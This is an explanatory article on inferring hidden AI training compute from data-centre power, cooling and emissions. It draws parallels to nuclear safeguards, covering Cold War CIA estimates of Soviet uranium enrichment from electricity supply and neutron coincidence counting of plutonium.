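# Estimating hidden AI training compute from power, heat and electromagnetic emissions: what passive measurement in nuclear safeguards shows

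## Working back from a signal to a hidden quantity

Passive measurement means measuring what an object or a site emits without probing it with radiation or otherwise stimulating a response. Nuclear inspectors use it to check how much plutonium a closed container holds. In recent years researchers have proposed similar measurements for data centres where companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models, so that one country could check how much computing another puts into AI. In both cases, an observer measures an effect and infers a hidden cause. How much the observer can infer depends heavily on what they already knew.

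An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check the mass that a plant operator has reported for a sealed can of plutonium oxide powder. Without opening the can, the inspector can place it in an instrument that counts the neutrons coming out, or in a calorimeter, which measures heat. Plutonium gives off heat at a low, steady rate as it decays, and more plutonium of the same kind gives off more watts.

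A satellite image of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers at one of the buildings, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centres, converts this count into 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat that the towers can remove. The towers' water flow, given in a permit document, yields almost exactly the same figure. Nearly all the electricity a computer draws becomes heat, so an analyst can use the cooling capacity to estimate the power supply, and from that the number of chips. However, the heat the site sheds on a given day may be much less than its cooling equipment can handle.

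### What the inspector has and the analyst lacks

The inspector's work is part of safeguards, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the technical means the agency uses to verify that states are meeting the commitments in their agreements with it. Material and sites are declared if the state has reported them, and undeclared if it was obliged to report them but did not. Under the most comprehensive agreements, the agency looks for missing declared material, undeclared production inside declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. The inspector measures the can as part of the search for missing material.

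Precision matters because the amounts of concern are small. The agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, is 8 kg. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, measurements that leave the item intact have an uncertainty of roughly 1 to 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 to 1 per cent for chemical analysis of samples. If the measurements of every can in an 800 kg store were off by 1 per cent in the same direction, the total error would be 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

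To reach even that precision, inspectors must first calibrate their measurements, using known examples to establish how the signal relates to the quantity. The IAEA does this with certified reference materials, whose properties a recognised body has documented along with their uncertainties. No certified reference data centres exist, and Epoch AI instead fitted its cooling model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It has been able to compare the model's estimates with the true cooling capacity in two cases. The model did very well in both, but two cases are little evidence that it can be trusted at a site whose owner wants to mislead the observer.

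### Forward models and inverse problems

A forward model is a calculation that runs from the hidden properties of a thing to the signal it should produce. Given the mass of plutonium in a can and its mixture of isotopes (forms of the element that differ in weight and in how fast they decay), a physicist can calculate the heat. An inverse problem runs the other way, from the signal to the properties. Siltanen (2014), in *General theory of inverse problems*, writes the situation as

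m = F(x) + ε

where x is the quantity that the observer wants, F is the forward model, ε is noise, and m is the measurement. The observer has m and wants x.

Almasy (2009) points out in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* that people usually call the problem they studied earlier the "direct" one, so which direction counts as "forward" is partly a matter of habit. More importantly, the direct problem tends to behave well, while the inverse problem often does not. For example, the contents of the can of plutonium determine its wattage, but the same wattage could come from a small mass of a hot mixture or a larger mass of a cooler one, because different isotopes of plutonium give off different amounts of heat per gram. Calorimetry therefore requires separate measurements of the isotopes and of americium, another heat-producing element in the sample, to convert watts to grams.

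### Hadamard's three conditions

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists for any data, is unique, and is stable, meaning that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) traces the conditions to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard in 1902.

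Uniqueness is the condition that gives most trouble in what follows. Moler (2019), in *The World's Simplest Impossible Problem*, a reprint of a column from 1990, tells of asking lunch companions to name two numbers whose average is 3. Two numbers with an average of 3 have a sum of 6, and the difficulty fits on two lines:

x + y = 6 fits 3 and 3, 6 and 0, 4 and 2, 23 and −17, and endlessly many other pairs.  
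x + y = 6 together with x − y = 2 fits only 4 and 2.

The second equation represents a second measurement, which must be of a different quantity, because measuring the same sum again, however carefully, would not rule out any of the pairs. Moler also tried the problem in MATLAB, a mathematical software package. One command returned 6 and 0, another returned 3 and 3, and neither reported a problem. The data allowed both answers, and the commands differed because the first is built to favor answers with few non-zero numbers and the second to favor small numbers. A definite figure from a computer model is therefore weak evidence that the measurements determined it.

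There may also be no solution. If two instruments measure the sum of the same two quantities and read 6.0 and 6.1, no pair of values fits both readings. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) describes the general case, in which there are more readings than unknowns and noise can push the data outside anything the forward model could produce. If the mismatch is small, analysts look for the closest fit, but a large mismatch suggests that the forward model is wrong. Epoch AI found a large mismatch at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where its model for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers.

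Stability is easiest to see with two nearly identical measurements. The equations x + y = 6 and x + 1.01y = 6.02 have one solution, x = 4 and y = 2. Raising the last reading from 6.02 to 6.03, a change of less than 0.2 per cent, changes the solution to x = 3 and y = 3. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) describes the standard measure of this sensitivity, the condition number, which limits how much larger the relative error in the answer can be than the relative error in the data. It is about 400 for these equations, so their unique solution is close to useless when the readings come from real instruments.

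Neutron measurements have the same problem. In *Multi-output Gaussian processes for inverse uncertainty quantification in neutron noise analysis*, Lartaud, Humbert and Garnier (2022) describe inferring a material's properties from related neutron detections as ill-posed, and warn that even data with little apparent noise can leave large uncertainty about the material. In *Uncertainty quantification in neutron and gamma time correlation measurements* (2024), the same researchers reduced the uncertainty by adding gamma-ray data.

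The other remedy is prior knowledge: Almasy notes that outside information about the solution, such as limits on how sharply it can vary, can make an unstable problem workable. Li argues that physical laws supply much of this knowledge in the natural sciences, because conservation of mass and energy rules out most of the answers that would otherwise fit, and that studies of human behaviour have no such laws. For a data centre, such laws cover only part of the inference. Conservation of energy ties its electricity use to its heat output as firmly as any physical law applies in a plutonium store, but no law of nature ties the electricity to AI training. That link depends on which chips the owner bought, how well the software runs on them, and what the owner chose to run. It also changes over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that the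 same number of operations needs much less power as hardware improves, whereas a gram of a given plutonium isotope emits neutrons at a rate that no operator can alter.

### Estimates and bounds

An ill-posed problem can still yield a useful bound on the hidden quantity, even when it cannot yield an estimate. An estimate is a best value for the quantity, ideally with a margin of error. A bound is a value that the quantity cannot exceed (an upper bound) or fall below (a lower bound), given stated assumptions. For example, the sum x + y = 6 gives no defensible estimate of x. But if x and y are masses, neither can be negative, so x is at most 6, and no second measurement is needed to show this.

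The bound holds only if we assume the numbers aren't negative. If negative numbers are allowed, 23 and −17 are possible again and there is no upper bound. A bound can also be correct but too loose to help. An upper bound of 6 is enough to show that x doesn't exceed 10, but not to show whether it exceeds 2. This matters for AI because several laws and proposed agreements attach duties to a fixed amount of computation, so an outside observer may only need to know whether a developer is above or below that amount.

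For training, the sum is a site's total computing, x is the part used for training, and y is everything else. An upper bound on the total is therefore also an upper bound on training. Raising the lower bound above zero is much harder, because the total alone is always compatible with no training.

### The units of computing

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, through a very long series of calculations, until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a whole site.

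Every chip has a peak speed on its data sheet, which real work does not reach, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload turns into useful operations. The quantities combine as follows:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Sites contain different chips, so analysts convert their computing capacity to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI sets it at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for calculations with 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format it believes most leading developers now use for training.

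IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The whole site uses more, mainly for cooling, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI distinguishes ordinary PUE, which is an average over time, from peak PUE, which is based on the site's capacity. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. A site with a total capacity of 120 MW has 100 MW for its computers at a ratio of 1.2, and about 86 MW at 1.4.

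For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the Omaha site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. At peak speed, that many chips would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a day and 10²⁷ FLOP in thirty days. If they all trained one model at an illustrative utilisation of 40 per cent, the estimate for the month would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The peak-speed figure is an upper bound for the month if the chip count is right and the work uses 8-bit numbers. The count is inferred, however, and Epoch AI expects only 80 per cent of its IT power figures to lie within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a careful observer would raise the bound.

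### Existence, capacity and training use

Discussions of monitoring AI from outside often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether a computing site exists at a given place, how much capacity it has, and how much of that capacity went into training. Nuclear safeguards treat finding an undeclared reactor as a separate task from detecting that the operator of a declared reactor has used it to make plutonium from undeclared uranium.

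*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed searching for undeclared data centres by their energy use and their visual, infrared and other electromagnetic signatures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power needs of 5,000 H100 chips at about 6 MW and considers that too little to reveal a secret site. Even somewhat larger loads are common. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and concludes that the size of a load does not show whether a site is used for AI. Epoch AI, which works largely from public sources and commercial images, put its own coverage at 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of what it misses is probably small or little reported rather than deliberately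 hidden.

Capacity is the easiest of the three to estimate for an observer who already has the address, as the fans at Omaha suggest. But capacity is the most power a site can draw, and Epoch AI reports that average consumption at the sites it covers is typically 60 to 80 per cent of that, because of idle time and maintenance.

Limits on AI development would usually apply to training use, but the fans give almost no information about it, because the same chips can train a new model, run experiments, or serve finished models to customers (inference). For Omaha, Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user and marks the entry "speculative". A power meter at the site may give better evidence. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm that training leaves in a facility's electricity use. On simulated data, their method detected at least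 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Such a detection raises the lower bound on training above zero, but the size of the run still depends on how many of the chips took part, for how long, and at what utilisation.

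## Cold War estimates of Soviet uranium enrichment from electricity supply

In the 1950s, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to estimate how much weapons uranium the Soviet Union was producing from the amount of electricity its plants used. They could not enter the plants, and the power supply left more traces outside them than the uranium did. This is the closest historical parallel to estimating computation from power, and the analysts' results can be checked against later Russian evidence.

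### From megawatts to enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.71 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for uranium bombs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 90 per cent for weapons. The first large Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, in which operators pump uranium hexafluoride, a gas made from uranium, through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move faster and pass through a little more often.

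The advantage is tiny. The two kinds of molecule have relative masses of 349 and 352, and the ratio of their average speeds is

√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

One pass through a perfect barrier therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 multiplies that ratio by about 1,260, which takes nearly 1,700 passes even in the ideal case. Diffusion needs so much electricity because the gas loses pressure at each barrier and compressors have to recompress it before the next one.

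Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of material with how far the plant has separated it. For a plant that turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of depleted waste, or "tails", the formula is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

where each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, assumes feed at 0.667 per cent, because the uranium had already been through plutonium reactors, and tails averaging 0.265 per cent. With those values, a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 211 SWU. The whole inference from power is then

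uranium per year = power × 8,760 hours ÷ energy per SWU ÷ SWU per kilogram

The last term adds little uncertainty. An operator with plenty of uranium can leave more uranium-235 in the tails and do less separation, but Podvig estimates that this makes Soviet production uncertain by about 5 per cent. Energy per SWU varies far more. To get an upper limit on production, an analyst has to divide the electricity supply by the lowest energy per SWU that the plant could plausibly achieve. A commonly quoted figure for later Western diffusion plants is about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU.

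### Reading the Urals grid from a photograph

*The Decryption of a Picture*, an article by Lowenhaupt that the CIA released in 1994, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves worked out how much power atomic sites in the Urals received. Reeves had controlled electricity flows around Boston for a power company before joining the agency's Nuclear Energy Division. He worked in megawatts and traced the lines that led to known or suspected atomic plants. A separate group of economic analysts estimated all the electricity generated in a region and subtracted ordinary consumption.

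Estimating the power left for enrichment by subtracting ordinary use from total generation magnifies errors. If a region generates 5,000 MW and ordinary users take 4,000 MW, a 5 per cent error in the figure for ordinary use changes the remainder by 20 per cent. Managers doubted that either method, or both together, would ever give reliable results.

In August 1958, Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture of the control room for the Urals grid in Sverdlovsk, from the July issue of the Soviet illustrated magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram of power stations, substations and transmission lines covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off part of the diagram. Neither man knew what the symbols meant, which voltages the diagram included, or which way was north.

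If the small dots on a substation stood for transformers, Reeves could estimate the power flowing through it within narrow limits. But if they stood for switches, he would have to calculate the flow from the number of lines and the output of the power stations connected to them.

Reeves first identified one long panel as the Kama hydroelectric station. Kama had an unusually large number of generators, 24, and a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how its lines connected. Soviet publications also mentioned two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a "South Substation" serving Sverdlovsk, which he followed across the board to identify more panels. He could check his reading against two other power stations that a British delegation had visited in 1957. One had five generators and the other had eight, and the panels he had assigned to them showed matching numbers of dots.

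Working out the rest took another five months. Reeves recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports from delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. Reconnaissance balloons had also photographed the tracks cut through the forest for power lines. Reeves found another copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher, and inferred from it that there was a large substation at Verkh Neyvinsk. This was the site of a diffusion plant, in the closed city now called Novouralsk.

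The technical press had reported two lines running to Sverdlovsk from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura, more than 100 miles to the north, but the board showed only one arriving. A Soviet book on 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Novouralsk instead of Sverdlovsk. Both lines went to the enrichment plant there, and only one continued south to Sverdlovsk. Another balloon photograph showed that the route bypassed the city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the power station existed to supply the atomic sites.

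In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the Novouralsk plant was supplied with 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent, about half of what the Oak Ridge enrichment site in Tennessee consumed. He was less certain about the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, which he estimated was supplied with 150 MW, plus or minus 30 per cent. Up to 100 MW apparently went to an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura.

That July, a U-2 spy plane photographed Novouralsk. The pictures showed that Reeves's figure was about 10 per cent too high, well within his stated margin, and that the dots were switches, as he had assumed. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the estimate for that site went unchecked. The complex near Nizhnyaya Tura turned out to make and store nuclear weapons, a purpose that nobody could have worked out from its 100 MW power supply.

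### What the power figure was worth

The U-2 pictures confirmed the electricity supply but not the amount of uranium. With 1,150 MW, the top of Reeves's range, and 2,500 kWh per SWU, the plant could have produced at most 4 million SWU a year, enough for about 19 tonnes of weapons uranium. Podvig puts its capacity at the end of 1957 at about 0.9 million SWU a year, enough for 4.3 tonnes, so the upper limit was correct but more than four times his estimate.

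The most likely explanation is that Soviet diffusion machines were inefficient. Correcting Reeves's figure for the 10 per cent error leaves just over 900 MW, which implies nearly 9,000 kWh per SWU with Podvig's capacity figure. This calculation is rough because some of the electricity may have served other purposes and the plant may already have been more efficient when the U-2 flew over. A modernisation programme that began in 1958 had doubled the site's capacity by 1962.

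By 1965, US analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into Soviet diffusion plants but were very unsure of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of their output, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (2004). To estimate efficiency reliably, they needed to know in detail what equipment the Soviets used and how they ran it, which they could not learn from a distance. Enrichment also releases no telltale gas like the krypton-85 that escapes when plants extract plutonium from reactor fuel.

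The analysts still had to estimate the weapons stockpile, although CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) called the lack of evidence on enrichment capacity "one of the most serious gaps" in US information. Several possible Soviet programmes fitted what they knew, so they calculated the stockpile from an average value. One of their illustrative tables goes from 12 one-megaton uranium weapons at the end of 1953 to 80 in mid-1957, but it doesn't show how widely the estimates could vary given the evidence.

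A later forecast of Soviet enrichment was much too high, judging by Podvig's history. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of an intelligence estimate from about 1961, reports cumulative Soviet production of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961 and a forecast of about 285,000 kg by mid-1966. The additional 209,000 kg would have required about 44 million SWU, or nearly 9 million a year. Podvig's figures for the four Soviet plants total only about 5 million SWU a year in 1963, halfway through the period. The analysts may have overestimated new construction as well as efficiency.

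Analysts could not use uranium supplies to correct the error. The same estimate put Soviet recoverable uranium at around 130,000 tonnes by the end of 1960. At Podvig's ratio of feed to product, that was enough for about 580 tonnes of weapons uranium, far more than anyone thought the plants had made.

### What secrecy could hide

By 1965, according to Bukharin, US intelligence had correctly identified all the Soviet centres that produced plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The centres were too large to hide from overhead cameras, but secrecy was far more effective at concealing what happened inside the buildings.

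The Soviet government put its most sensitive nuclear plants in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps. Censors read the residents' letters, and plant staff communicated with Moscow mostly by landline and microwave links, which were harder to intercept than short-wave radio. Couriers carried the most sensitive documents. Few people inside the system knew production figures. Mikhail Gladyshev, a former chief engineer at a plutonium plant, recalled that only the director of the wider complex knew the production plans.

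Soviet planners also considered how heat could reveal a plant. In November 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the atomic project, urged his superiors to move the first plutonium complex to the shore of Lake Kyzyltash. At the original site, the plant would have needed cooling towers, whose steam could have given it away, especially in winter. Lake water could cool it without towers. Others objected that the lake would serve as a landmark for enemy aircraft, but Kurchatov pointed out that the area had many lakes of similar shape. The government built the complex there.

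### The centrifuge and the conversion factor

A gas centrifuge separates uranium hexafluoride in a rapidly spinning tube. Heavier molecules move towards the wall, and scoops draw off the slightly enriched and slightly depleted gas separately. Each machine does little separation, so a plant connects thousands of them. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) traces the successful Soviet design to early 1952. Its rotor stood on a thin needle, with a magnetic bearing at the top, and the housing acted as a pump that removed leaking gas. These features reduced friction, so the rotor needed little power to keep spinning. A centrifuge plant also avoids the energy-intensive recompression of gas after every barrier that gaseous diffusion requires.

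The Soviet Union finished replacing diffusion with centrifuges around 1990. Bukharin reports that electricity use for enrichment fell about tenfold as a result, while capacity grew two- to threefold. Energy per SWU therefore fell by a factor of 20 to 30. Dividing the diffusion rate of 2,500 kWh per SWU by a middle value of 25 gives 100 kWh per SWU for centrifuges. The table applies both rates to a plant that draws 100 MW all year, the amount Reeves thought might be going to the unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura.

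| 100 MW for one year (876 million kWh) | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 100 kWh |
| Separative work | 0.35 million SWU | 8.8 million SWU |
| 90 per cent uranium | 1.7 tonnes | 42 tonnes |

At 20 kg per warhead, a figure Podvig uses, this is the difference between about 80 warheads and about 2,000. To choose between them, the analyst needs to know which machines are in the building, since measuring the 100 MW more precisely would not help. An analyst of a data centre likewise needs to know which chips it contains.

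### When the Soviet Union switched, and when US analysts knew

The Soviet government ordered a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges in October 1955. It began operating at Novouralsk in 1957, the year before *Ogonëk* published its photograph, but its capacity of about 1,500 SWU a year was negligible. In August 1960 the government ordered a full-scale plant at the same site. Bukharin dates the opening of its three phases to 1962–64, while Podvig dates it to 1964–66. Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70 per cent of all Soviet separative work up to 1988.

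US specialists already knew about gas centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports that the Manhattan Project tried centrifuges during the Second World War but dropped them because they kept breaking down, and that by early 1960 US policymakers had become aware that centrifuges could help nuclear weapons spread. *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, March 1964), a secret study at Oak Ridge, examined how likely other countries were to succeed in making a bomb with an open or clandestine centrifuge plant.

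Bukharin's study of Cold War intelligence quotes a July 1964 US estimate that judged significant Soviet production by centrifuge "unlikely" because the diffusion plants were so large. If Bukharin's dates are right, the centrifuge plant at Novouralsk was already fully operational. If Podvig's are right, its first phase was only starting up that year, and the judgement was close to correct at the time but out of date within two years. The reasoning was weak in either case, because huge diffusion plants also meant huge electricity bills, which gave the Soviet Union a strong motive to replace them.

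The power supply would not have revealed the new plant. Podvig puts its capacity at about 0.72 million SWU a year, which raised the site's total capacity by 40 per cent. At 100 kWh per SWU, it would have drawn about 8 MW. Even if early centrifuges used several times as much electricity as later ones, that would have been within Reeves's margin of error for the site, which was ±150 MW.

Five years later, the Americans were still unsure about Soviet centrifuges. *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of a top-secret document from September 1969, mentions Soviet experiments with centrifuges only as speculation. By 1971, centrifuges at Novouralsk had a capacity of 4.88 million separative work units (SWU) a year, against 1.3 million for the site's last diffusion plant. None of these accounts gives a date when US analysts confirmed the switch from diffusion to centrifuges.

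Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later wrote that the concealment lasted more than 30 years. Soviet officials chose not to object when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet project, went home and patented the design in the West, because objecting might have revealed their own interest in it. Sinev's account is good evidence that the Soviet side wanted to keep the secret, but weaker evidence that it stayed secret for that long.

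An upper limit calculated from electricity supply by assuming diffusion no longer holds once a plant may contain centrifuges. Analysts could have restored the limit by assuming 100 kWh per SWU everywhere, but Reeves's 1,150 MW would then have allowed nearly 480 tonnes of weapons uranium a year, more than a third of the roughly 1,250 tonnes that Podvig estimates the Soviet Union produced in its entire history. Trends also became ambiguous. A fall in electricity use could mean that a country was enriching less uranium or, as in the Soviet Union, that it was enriching more with better machines.

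## Coincidence counting: finding plutonium by neutrons that arrive together

Each plutonium isotope emits neutrons at a fixed rate per gram, which gives inspectors a firmer basis for measuring plutonium than the CIA's analysts had for estimating uranium from electricity. But other processes in the same container also produce neutrons. Coincidence counting, which became a routine safeguards method in the 1970s, uses the neutrons' timing to tell the sources apart.

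*Passive Nondestructive Assay of Nuclear Materials*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory reference book (Reilly, Ensslin and Smith, 1991), explains that safeguards agencies needed measurements that were faster than chemical analysis and left the material unaltered. Coincidence counting is the most widely used such measurement for plutonium, according to *Neutron coincidence counting*, a page by the Hungarian institute IKI.

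### Single neutrons and groups

A plutonium nucleus occasionally splits without any outside cause. This spontaneous fission usually releases several neutrons at almost the same moment. *The High-Level Neutron Coincidence Counter (HLNCC)* (Krick and Menlove, 1979), a manual written at Los Alamos for users such as IAEA inspectors, reports that in plutonium-240 about 5 per cent of these fissions release no neutron, 21 per cent release one, 32 per cent two, 28 per cent three, and 13 per cent four or more.

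Plutonium also emits alpha particles, each made of two protons and two neutrons. An alpha particle that strikes the nucleus of a light element, such as oxygen or fluorine, can knock out a single neutron. The rate depends on the sample's chemical form. In Krick and Menlove's tables, a gram of plutonium-239 produces 45 such neutrons a second as an oxide and about 4,300 as a fluoride.

This makes the total number of neutrons a poor guide to mass. A kilogram of plutonium that is 95 per cent plutonium-239 and 4.5 per cent plutonium-240 emits about 46,000 neutrons a second from spontaneous fission, whatever its chemical form. Alpha particles add roughly 50,000 a second if the material is an oxide, but nearly 5 million if it is a fluoride. An inspector who counted every neutron and assumed the sample was an oxide could badly overestimate its mass if it contained some fluorine.

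Neutrons produced by alpha particles arrive singly and at random times, while neutrons from a fission arrive in a group. An instrument that registers only the excess of closely spaced neutrons is therefore mostly unaffected by the material's chemistry.

### Wartime measurements of neutron fluctuations

Physicists at Los Alamos were already studying these groups in 1944. Feynman, de Hoffmann and Serber, in *Dispersion of the Neutron Emission in U235 Fission*, describe experiments on the "water boiler", a small reactor that ran on uranium in solution. They counted neutrons in many time intervals of equal length and compared the variance of the counts, c, with their average:

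(average of c² − square of the average of c) ÷ average of c = 1 + Y

If the neutrons arrive independently, Y is zero. If they arrive in groups, some intervals contain a whole group and others contain none of it, so the counts vary more and Y is positive. The physicists recorded 2,200 intervals of 283 milliseconds over about 12 hours and obtained a Y of 4.17, which means the variance was more than five times what independent neutrons would have produced. The first report on the fluctuations, DeHoffman's *Statistical fluctuations in the water boiler and the dispersion of neutrons*, is dated 27 June 1944.

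Much of the grouping came from chain reactions in the reactor, in which neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. The physicists had a theory of these chains and had measured how many counts their detector registered per fission, so they could calculate how much the number of neutrons varies from one fission to the next. Inspectors use the same statistics in reverse, taking the number of neutrons per fission as known and inferring from the groups how many fissions are taking place in the can.

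### Inside the counter

Krick and Menlove's instrument consists of six polyethylene slabs that form a hexagonal well about 18 cm across. The inspector lowers the can of plutonium into the well. Each slab holds three tubes of helium-3, a light isotope of helium that readily absorbs slow neutrons. Neutrons from fission are too fast for the gas to absorb many of them until they slow down by colliding with the hydrogen in the polyethylene. When a helium-3 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it breaks into two charged fragments, which produce an electrical pulse.

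The whole detector weighs about 35 kg, light enough to take to a plant. It registers about 12 per cent of the neutrons from the sample, so the chance of registering both neutrons of a given pair is the square of that, about 1.4 per cent.

Slowing down also spreads the neutrons out in time. A neutron lasts 33 microseconds (millionths of a second) in the counter on average, which is called the die-away time, and the probability that it is still there after t microseconds is e^(−t/33). Two neutrons that left a nucleus together may therefore produce pulses tens of microseconds apart. At 10,000 pulses a second, unrelated pulses are 100 microseconds apart on average, so many fall that close together by chance.

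The counter removes these accidental coincidences with a shift register, an electronic memory through which pulses move one step at a time, so that their position records how long ago they arrived. For every pulse, the circuit carries out the equivalent of these steps:

1. It waits 4.5 microseconds for the amplifiers to recover.
2. It counts the pulses in the next 32 microseconds. These include real coincidences (R), from the same fission, and accidental ones (A).
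3. It waits about 1,000 microseconds, some 30 die-away times, until practically no neutron from the original fission can remain.
4. It counts for another 32 microseconds. Any pulses in this second window are accidental.

Subtracting the second count from the first leaves R. With these settings, the first window captures slightly over half of the related pulses:

e^(−4.5/33) × (1 − e^(−32/33)) ≈ 0.54

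A longer window would capture more of them but also more accidental pulses. Krick and Menlove found that the error for a 600 g sample of plutonium oxide was smallest with a window of 42 microseconds. The best setting available on the instrument was 32 microseconds.

They also give the readings from a 100-second measurement of an oxide sample. The counter registered 1,040,216 pulses in total, 387,957 coincidences in the first windows and 346,241 in the second. The difference, 41,716, is the real signal, so almost nine in ten of the apparent coincidences were accidental. The inspector can check the accidental count independently, because it should equal the square of the pulse rate times the width of the window:

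10,402² × 0.000032 × 100 seconds ≈ 346,260

This agrees with the reading to within 0.01 per cent. A larger discrepancy would point to a faulty circuit or a changing background.

Subtraction removes the accidental coincidences on average, but their random variation stays in the result. The standard deviation of R is about √(387,957 + 346,241), or 857, which is 2.1 per cent of the signal. To reduce this to 0.25 per cent, the inspector would have to count for 6,750 seconds, nearly two hours. A bigger sample hardly helps, because doubling the mass doubles the real coincidences but quadruples the accidental ones.

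Newer instruments store the arrival time of each pulse, and software sorts the pulses later. IKI's *Digital signal processing in neutron coincidence counting* describes one that can reproduce the function of a shift register and discard data from a defective channel afterwards.

### Plutonium-240 effective mass

The counter hardly responds to plutonium-239, the isotope best suited to weapons. A gram of plutonium-239 undergoes about one spontaneous fission every 100 seconds, compared with 471 a second for a gram of plutonium-240. Nearly all the signal comes from plutonium-240 and the two other isotopes with even mass numbers, 238 and 242.

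Inspectors express the signal as a plutonium-240 effective mass, the mass of pure plutonium-240 that would give the same coincidence rate as the actual mixture. Thornton (2007), in *Development of a Portable Neutron Coincidence Counter for Field Measurements*, gives the formula as

m_eff = 2.52 m₂₃₈ + m₂₄₀ + 1.68 m₂₄₂

where each m on the right is the mass of that isotope. The weights reflect how often a gram of the isotope fissions and how many neutrons each fission releases. For example, plutonium-238 fissions about 2.3 times as often as plutonium-240 and releases slightly more neutrons each time. Krick and Menlove used weights of 2.49 and 1.57, which they expected to revise. The choice matters little when plutonium-240 dominates, as it usually does.

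Converting the effective mass to total plutonium requires the share of each isotope, f:

total plutonium = m_eff ÷ (2.52 f₂₃₈ + f₂₄₀ + 1.68 f₂₄₂)

These shares depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. A reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium-239, and over time more of that plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Low-burnup plutonium, from fuel that spent a short time in the reactor, is therefore mostly plutonium-239, while reactor-grade plutonium, typically from power stations, contains much more plutonium-240.

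*Passive Assay of Plutonium Metal Plates using a Fast-Neutron Multiplicity Counter* (Di Fulvio, Shin and colleagues, 2017) lists the isotopes in two sets of fuel plates at Idaho National Laboratory, one with a low-burnup composition and the other close to reactor-grade. The table scales the paper's figures to larger masses.

| | Low-burnup plates | Reactor-grade plates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plutonium-239 | 95% | 76% |
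| Effective mass per kilogram of plutonium | 45 g | 239 g |
| Plutonium that gives a 45 g signal | 1 kg | 0.19 kg |
| Plutonium that gives a 363 g signal | 8 kg | 1.5 kg |

Krick and Menlove measured 6.3 real coincidences a second per gram of plutonium-240 in a small sample. At that rate, either a kilogram of the low-burnup material or 190 g of the reactor-grade material would give about 285 a second, ignoring the further fissions that neutrons set off inside a sample. Counting for longer would not help the inspector choose between the two masses. As the last row shows, a single count rate could come from 8 kg of plutonium, which is one significant quantity, or from less than a fifth of that mass.

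### Where the isotope ratios come from

The operator's declaration is the simplest source for the plutonium's isotopic composition, but inspectors need a way to check it, because an operator who had replaced some of the plutonium would have good reason to declare the wrong isotopes.

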